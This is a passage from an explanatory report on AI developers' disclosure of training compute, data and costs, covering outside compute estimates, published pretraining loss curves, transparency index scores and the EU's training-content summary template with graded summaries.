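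The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing final runs, but it isn't comparable to a rival's whole research budget, which covers more than a final run. At the same rate, Olmo 3's 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1.38 million GPU-hours, would cost about $2.75 million.

DeepSeek's later reports disclose compute less consistently. For R1, a reasoning model built on V3, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. That figure excludes the cost of V3. For V3.2, in December 2025, it reported that post-training compute exceeded 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. For V3, shown in the table above, post-training took about 0.2 percent as much chip time as pretraining.

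The *DeepSeek-V4* report does not include a table of GPU-hours and cost. Readers can still estimate the pretraining compute for the larger model, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as for V3. Without the GPU-hours, readers cannot check this estimate against hardware use.

### Estimating the compute of closed models

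For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the parameter count (*N*) or the number of training tokens (*D*). Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charted the leading models over time and found that none had a training-compute figure published by its developer. Almost none of the models from the past year had an outside estimate either.

Most of the available figures are estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) warn that these estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. With an error of that size, the true figure behind an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and Ritchie notes that these are mostly the most advanced ones.

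In December 2026, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This gave outsiders a figure to compare their guesses with. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to a post by Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. McCandlish added that people generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

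In response to a single sentence from Anthropic, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov cut his estimate of the training compute for its Opus 4 models by a factor of four. He described the change in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a page on the forum LessWrong. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6*ND* formula. His new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because he had worked partly from prices and likely profit margins, he also had to change his assumptions about how efficiently Anthropic runs its chips.

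That sentence does not identify the models or give a figure for any of them. Nesov points out that, because of the word "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded the limit. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the limit applies to all of training, including post-training.

### The pretraining loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish a measure of what their compute achieves. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when predicting text. For each token in a test document, the developer takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, reverses the sign, and averages the results:

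loss = −(1/*T*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is one of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity by raising *e* to the power of the loss. Until recently, large developers kept their loss figures secret.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released information about the company's progress to help developers agree on shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that this also gave competitors a clearer picture of that progress. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and wait to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

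OpenAI measured models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

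*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to data covering 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR's range for the speedup was four to ten times, as Radar Digital reports, and measures of what the models could do did not accelerate as much.

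Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have neither the code nor the pretrained models, so they have to consider whether the method could have produced part of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it did but relays two concerns. The set of test code is small, as OpenAI admits. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

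A new tokenizer can change the loss per token even if the model is no better or worse. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's total error on the file is 900, for a loss of 0.9 per token. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss becomes 1.0 per token.

Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Technical reports usually cover models that customers can already use, so this disclosure came earlier than usual.

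Each company measured loss on its own code, so comparing the two curves doesn't show which company is ahead. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of post-training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief gives their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities as 127 and 142.5. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

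### How developers divide their compute

Figures for single models do not show what a company does with the rest of its chips. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers also publish how they allocate compute. Part of the company's reasoning is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

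EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for one week, July 13 to 20. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent. These are shares of research and development compute, not of the company's total compute, and they may overlap because AI agents can do safety research.

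*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing lists a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If the week in July was typical and both documents define research in the same way, safety work used between about $270 million and $530 million of compute in those six months. The range is wide because "most" could mean anything above half.

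Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals are easier to estimate than the compute used for one model, because chip purchases, rental contracts and company accounts all provide evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for five large developers. The estimates count the chips each developer uses rather than those it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity.

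Allocation figures depend heavily on who sorts the work into categories. A company under pressure to show restraint could count a training run as safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job's GPU-hours and details such as chip type, user, model and data, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic has said it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor these measures.

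### What compute figures are for

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and laws in California and New York apply to models above 10²⁶. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the European threshold but below the two states' threshold. Compute is a useful measure for regulation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas a model's dangerous skills may become apparent only in tests afterward.

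Small differences in counting can put a model above or below a threshold. By the estimate above, pretraining the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If post-training added 10 percent, as it did for V3.2, the total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

Forecasters need compute figures to separate two causes of progress, which Bachler and his co-authors distinguish as growth in compute and growth in "know-how", or better methods. Progress that depends on compute could slow down, because chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. Better methods face fewer such limits. Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's methods would with 100 times the compute. If the developer actually used 10 times as much, better methods account for the other factor of 10. But if that compute figure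 could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way, better methods could have contributed anything from a factor of 300 to nothing.

Forecasts of how many models a law will cover have the same weakness. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Such forecasts start from estimates of the compute used in past training runs, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those estimates were too high.

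Chip time is the most useful figure for environmental accounting. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If each chip draws that much, the 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. DeepSeek-V3 would use about 2 gigawatt-hours on the same assumption. Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity and the accounting method. Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes reflects the local grid, but Meta also reports zero in the model card because it buys enough renewable energy to match its use.

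Critics object that developers count compute in different ways. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, predicted that companies' figures would not be comparable and noted that an operation on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new chip. Chip speed does not affect a count of operations, but other choices do. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the true count from 6*ND* to about 8*ND*. Others may leave out the compute used to write synthetic data, or count 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. A common rule could settle most of these questions. California's law does so in part by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, so differences of a third are minor by comparison.

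The other objection, that compute predicts capability poorly, is stronger. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model and beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. McCandlish has argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold be lowered to 10²⁵, even though this would bring more of its own models under regulation. McCandlish also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

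Barnett used his catalog of innovations to test how caps on compute would have affected innovation, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow it dramatically.

These are good reasons not to regulate by compute alone, but they are not reasons to withhold the figures. If a model performs far better than expected for its compute, its developer has found better methods, and rivals may soon be able to build something similar with fewer chips. Outsiders can notice this only if they know how much compute the model took.

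## What studies that score many reports find

Individual reports show what some developers disclose, but not how common each kind of disclosure is or whether it is becoming rarer. To find out, researchers have scored many developers or reports against the same criteria. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored companies. Islam and Zaman, who compared Meta's Llama reports, also scored 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, scored technical reports.

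| Study | Sample | What earned credit | Who did the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, one leading model each | 100 yes-or-no criteria, from training data to how people use the model | Two researchers for every criterion |
| Islam and Zaman | 41 releases from 17 model families | 24 of the same criteria, applied only to pretraining | ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors checked it |
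| Türkoğlu | 40 reports on open-weight models | Token count, compute, data mixture, and tests of what the report presents as new | Two language models, with a third to settle disagreements |

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to describe their own practices. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers compiled reports from public documents for six other companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers then independently judged each company on each criterion. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion.

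The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Training data was one of the weakest areas. Five of the criteria cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas or kinds of source, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it from the description. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. AI21 Labs nevertheless earned 92 percent of the points for explaining how it acquired its data.

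Disclosure of compute was little better. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. They were also the only two to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training with its experiments. The final pretraining run was a fifth of the total, which gives some idea of how much DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out.

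### How much of the decline is real

The drop of 17 points exaggerates how far individual companies changed. Wan and colleagues scored nine companies in both years, and the scores of seven fell. For the eight whose scores can be worked out for both years, the average fell by about six points, from about 53 to 47. The four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average.

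Individual companies' scores also moved widely in both directions, which the averages don't show. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Mistral from 55 to 18, and Meta from 60 to 31. (The paper also gives 28 for Meta, but only 31 fits the overall average.) Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two highest scorers in 2023 and the two lowest by 2025.

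Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because the criteria changed. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new, 36 were reworked from older ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it trained for in post-training. Others became easier to meet. A company now has to disclose only its five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of all sources. If it lacks some information, such as the electricity used by a rented data center, it can earn the point by saying so and naming who has it.

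The nine unchanged criteria give the clearest evidence that companies withheld more. In 2024, AI21 Labs put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the corresponding information. The answers cover different models each year, so neither company withdrew the older information, but customers of the newer models know less about them.

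A company's own effort also affects its score. The seven companies that described their own practices averaged 54, and the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. The gap was widest for data, compute and the other inputs to a model. On 59 percent of those criteria, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Some of these companies disclosed facts they had never published before, so the index creates part of the transparency it measures. Companies could also respond to their first scores, and doing so raised scores by almost ten points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. IBM phrased nearly all its answers like the researchers' sample answers.

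This matters for the trend because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because of that choice and partly because it moved from an open-weight model to a closed one. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. On the six criteria that any outsider can check, such as whether the weights are available, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a much narrower gap.

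For the six companies that did not write reports, a low score could also mean that the researchers overlooked relevant material. Wan and colleagues tested this by having an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found overlooked material on 8 to 17 criteria. But at most one of those criteria concerned data, compute or other inputs, so oversights are unlikely to explain the low scores in those areas.

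The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores.

### Missing and late reports

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025, after describing Llama 3 in great detail the year before. The lack of a report accounts for some of the points Meta lost. Meta met the criteria for describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples for Llama 2, but not for Llama 4.

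Meta disclosed some facts about Llama 4 by other means. It reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and emissions of 1,999 tonnes, or about 271 tonnes per million GPU-hours. The same calculation for the largest Llama 3.1 model gives 290, so the figures are at least consistent with each other. But Meta lost the point for hardware because it no longer gave the number of chips.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before explaining how it had tested the model. It opened an experimental version in March 2025, published a short model card several weeks later, and followed with a full technical report in June. The index awards its point for risk evaluation only to developers that publish the results when they release the model. Google was not among the four companies that earned this point.

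### Gains and losses within model families

Islam and Zaman applied the same 24 criteria to every release, which avoided the problem of changing criteria. They accepted evidence from technical reports, model cards, code repositories and dataset documentation. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed a score, and both authors then checked every decision. The second author saw the first author's decisions, so the study has no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

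The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10 and the lowest fully open score was 14. The study's design partly causes this gap, because publishing code and data makes a model fully open and also earns points.

Across 24 comparisons of a release with the previous one in its family, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Releases lost credit on 38 criteria and gained it on 28. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for V2 to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for the smaller V4 model.

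A score can stay the same while the information behind it changes. Ai2's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both earned 17 points, but they met different criteria:

| Criterion | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out | No | Yes |
| Mix of subject areas or kinds of source | No | Yes |
| Type and number of chips | No | Yes |
| Amount of compute in the final run | Yes | No |
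| Who provided the computers | Yes | No |
| Which earlier models it derives from, if any | Yes | No |
| Other criteria met | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The newer documentation is more useful to website owners who want to block a crawler but less useful to people who want to know where Ai2 trained the model, and the total scores don't help either group.

Readers can sometimes still estimate a figure after a developer has lost the point for disclosing it. Ai2 no longer earns credit for disclosing compute, but the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* formula gives up to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

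The study can also leave out the most serious kind of lapse, publishing no report at all, because Islam and Zaman generally included a release only if it had a technical report. Their Llama sequence ends with Llama 3.1, after a rise from 6 points to 8, so Meta's failure to publish a report for Llama 4 does not appear as a decline.

### Token counts without recipes

Türkoğlu sampled reports linked from the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, widely used software for running open models. Of the 64 suitable reports, Türkoğlu drew 40 at random, with a share from each period between 2020 and 2026. The sample leaves out the least documented models, because 80 of the library's 171 language-model designs have no linked paper.

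Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens and 12 gave the compute. Only two described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. One report, for Ai2's OLMoE, gave all three.

The figure of two is the least certain, because the language models that read the reports often disagreed about mixtures. Türkoğlu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

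κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each chose each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On data mixtures, the two models agreed on 30 of the 40 reports, or 75 percent. Chance alone would have produced about 64 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.30. On compute, they agreed on 95 percent and kappa was 0.88. A program confirmed that every passage the models quoted was in the report, but no person has yet checked whether the models interpreted those passages correctly.

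At least one of these judgments conflicts with the other study of open models. Türkoğlu's coders gave the first OLMo model the lowest rating for its data mixture, but Islam and Zaman judged that outsiders could rebuild its data. The studies probably disagree because Türkoğlu's coders read only the technical report, while Islam and Zaman also looked at the published dataset and its documentation. A developer that describes its data thoroughly in a separate document would get a low rating under Türkoğlu's method.

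Türkoğlu mainly wanted to know whether developers had tested the ideas their reports present as new. A model may do well because of a new design, better data or more training. To separate these, a developer has to train one version with the new part and another without it, keeping everything else the same. The 40 reports contained 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training. Only 19 came with such a test, 20 with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 with no comparison. Some of the untested ideas may still work, but the reports give other engineers little reason to copy them.

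Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for future reports:

1. For each part presented as new, compare the model with and without it, or state that nobody ran this test.
2. Report more than one training run, or state that the result comes from a single run.
3. Test competing models under the same conditions, and mark any scores copied from elsewhere.
4. Make the model available for outside evaluation, and report any results from third parties.
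5. Give the data mixture, the token count and the compute.
6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, give the origin of each borrowed part, and put its established name next to any new one.
7. Describe how the model's code differs from that of the most similar public model.

A developer can follow several of these rules without any extra computing, by admitting what it did not do. The fifth rule allows some secrecy, since a developer that cannot disclose a figure can say that it is withholding it. Türkoğlu scored the 40 reports on items matching the first five rules. No report met more than three, and 24 met none.

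The reports on OLMoE and Mistral 7B fall short in different ways. The OLMoE report has a table of the data mixture and gives a total of 5.133 trillion tokens. It also states that training used 256 H100 chips for about ten days. That is roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $123,000 at the $2 rate that DeepSeek assumed. The report includes a controlled test for each of its four claims of novelty, but it does not specify whether its results come from one training run or several, and it includes no outside evaluation.

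The Mistral 7B report doesn't disclose the training data, token count or compute, but the developers reran all the competing models with their own test software and mention an independent human evaluation. A customer choosing between models could therefore learn something about how the model performs, but a researcher could learn almost nothing about why. Islam and Zaman, who scored only pretraining disclosure, gave the Mistral 7B family 1 point out of 24.

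### Mozilla's review of open releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the standards of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Mozilla found that none came with the "data recipe" that the OSI requires.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has one definition for open-source software and another for open-source AI, and Mozilla's presentation does not clearly distinguish them. The ten points printed with its chart come from the software definition, which does not mention training data. The data requirement comes from the Open Source AI Definition, so a model can have an approved open-source license without meeting that definition. According to the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have such a license.

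Mozilla's count of zero probably reflects which releases it chose. Islam and Zaman used a criterion based on two of the AI definition's data requirements, which call for lists of all public training data and all data available from third parties, with directions for obtaining both. All 14 of their fully open releases met it. Mozilla itself praises a Swiss model released with its weights, data and training code in the introduction to its report. It is safer to conclude that the best-known open releases lack a data recipe, although several less popular ones have one.

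The European Open Source AI Index gives more detail on individual models. It lists a base model's training data separately from that of the version people use. A developer that publishes its pretraining data but keeps its post-training data secret therefore cannot hide the difference behind a single label such as "open".

### Where the studies agree

The three scoring studies cover different samples, but some of their counts can be compared. Each cell gives the number of companies, releases or reports that met the standard.

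| What the developer disclosed | Wan and colleagues (of 13) | Islam and Zaman (of 41) | Türkoğlu (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Mix of subject areas or kinds of source | 1 or 2 | 3 | Not counted |
| Data or mixture that an outsider could rebuild | 1 or 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Training compute | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | 0 | Not counted |

In all three studies, developers disclosed the amount of data much more often than they described the data well enough for someone to rebuild it. The figures for open models probably overstate how much developers disclose in general, because both studies of those models excluded releases without a suitable report or paper.

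Train-test overlap matters because a model can do well on a test by having seen the questions during training. The agreement on overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Islam and Zaman took their criterion from the index. That criterion is strict and requires a developer to report the overlap for every test whose results it publishes. Meta measured overlap for several important tests of Llama 3.1 and explained its method, but it earned no credit because it did not cover all of them. The zeros in both studies therefore do not mean that developers disclose nothing about overlap.

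Differences in the rules also explain most of the disagreement about compute. Islam and Zaman required developers to report total compute and explain how they calculated it. They gave Llama 3.1 no credit, although Meta had published a total. Türkoğlu credited DeepSeek-V3 with disclosing compute based on its report, while Islam and Zaman did not.

### What a score measures

A score counts the disclosures that meet a rule, whether or not anyone can use them. Naming a cloud provider earns one point, as does describing a corpus well enough for others to rebuild it. Nine of the 13 companies in the index earned the first point, and at most two earned the second. A buyer or regulator who sees only the total cannot tell which kind of information a company provided.

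Some rules also fit open models badly. All 14 fully open releases scored zero for giving outsiders access to their data, even though anyone can download much of it. To score, the developer must name an independent organization that has direct access, and a developer that has published its data has little reason to name one. None of the 14 met the criterion on languages either, because it requires a breakdown of the corpus by language and an account of how the developer identified each language. Researchers with the data could produce that breakdown themselves, which they could not do for a closed model with the same score.

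The scores also do not measure whether a statement is true. Islam and Zaman did not inspect any training data or try to reproduce a model, and Türkoğlu's program checked only that quotations were genuine. A developer that published a false token count would earn the same point as one that published the correct figure. Meta visibly miscalculated the share of interruptions that faulty chips caused in its Llama 3 run, but it would not have lost points for that under any of the 24 criteria.

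## What disclosure laws have produced

Developers published most of the information described so far voluntarily, but two laws now require them to publish some of it. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to summarize the content they trained their models on, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. The laws have produced dozens of new documents, but those from the largest developers add little to what those companies had already disclosed.

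Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model they offer in the EU, including models with open licenses. The summary is due by the day of release for models released since August 2, 2025, and by August 2, 2027 for older models. The European Commission could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026.

### The European template

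The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Contact details, model name, release date, any earlier model it modified | – |
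| Size and content | A size range for each medium, types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact size; share of each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licenses from rightsholders, and for which media | Names of licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, general description of the rest | All other names |
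| Web pages it crawled | Crawler names and behavior, dates, types of site, largest domains | Smaller domains; individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other products | Amount of data |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it, or a description if they are not on the market | Amount of data |
| Other sources | A description, for example of labels it paid people to write | Names and amounts |
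| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected data for quality |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-3's training data and Olmo 3's both fall in the middle range, although Olmo 3's is more than ten times as large. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion tokens", is the same as the top range, so it satisfies the rule.

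A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data used in the same medium. For pages that a developer crawled itself, the form requires it to list the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 2 million domains would have to name 200,000. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this list.

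The domain list does not have to cover pages that a developer took from Common Crawl, because they count as a public dataset. A developer that got all its web text there would not have to name any websites. Readers could search Common Crawl's own records for a site, but they would need to know which snapshots the developer used.

To account for trade secrets, the Commission varies the required detail by data source. It requires the most detail about public datasets, whose contents are not secret, and very little about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know what they licensed. It does not require disclosure of the data mixture.

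As a result, a novelist could read a complete and honest summary and still not learn whether a model was trained on her book. If her publisher licensed it, the summary would show only that the developer had licensed some text. If the book was in a private collection from a data broker, the summary might describe the collection without naming it. If the book was on a small website, the summary might not list the site. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will not check for individual works.

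### What regulators can see

Besides the public summary, developers must prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a copyright policy, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers give the technical documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must cover the origin and selection of the training data, the training compute and the energy used. The AI Office can therefore obtain figures for closed models that outsiders can only estimate.

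The EU AI Office can also test a model itself and require a developer to correct a problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even this access is incomplete because developers do not have to identify the choices they made. For example, a developer chooses when it has tested a model enough, but a regulator may see only the test results. She proposes a public list of such choices that developers would have to report on, though they would remain free to choose.

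### How researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been collecting and grading the public summaries for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with funding from Mozilla. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which divides the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. A sufficient answer earns 1 point, a partly sufficient answer 0.5 and an insufficient answer 0. Important questions count for more, and a model's score excludes questions that do not apply to it.

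Each summary gets two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on the document). As with the earlier scoring studies, a good grade does not show that a developer's statements are true. One researcher scored each summary and then reviewed the scores with a second researcher, so the lack of recorded disagreements is only weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

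The published totals also do not match the stated method, which is to average the scores for each section of the form. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, has section scores for usefulness that average about 70 percent, but its published total is 86. Bielik, a Polish model, has section scores that average about 83 percent, but its published total is 71. Using the stated method would reverse their order but would not change which summaries came first and last, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

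In January 2026, the researchers found summaries for only four models: SmolLM3, Bielik, the Swiss model Apertus and the image generator Bria 3.2. In late March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still reported only four providers, all with small or open-source models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that followed the template, although the requirement had applied to new models for more than seven months.

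The number of public summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on August 7, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. By December, the running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The timing suggests that developers responded more to the prospect of penalties than to the legal duty. But the count overstates how widely the practice has spread. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 ungraded summaries, and some of those cover old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

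These are the grades for some of the developers on the list:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | 2 | B and C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | One C+, seven C | D+ |
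| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Only ten of the 64 summaries earned an A or B for both transparency and usefulness. They came from six developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn.

Some of the gap reflects differences in the data each developer used. Bria AI trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data. The form requires very little information about such data, so the company could score well without naming a single source. A small developer that relies on published datasets can fill in much of the form with names and links. More of the form applies to OpenAI and Google, which have crawlers, licensing deals and hundreds of millions of users. This does not excuse leaving out the list of crawled domains, which the form explicitly requires. In August, the lab found that no developer had named the sites it crawled.

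The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic six, and OpenAI and IBM four each, even though IBM came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary because one summary may cover several models. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second if Sol is a version of Luna.

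### What separates a strong summary from a weak one

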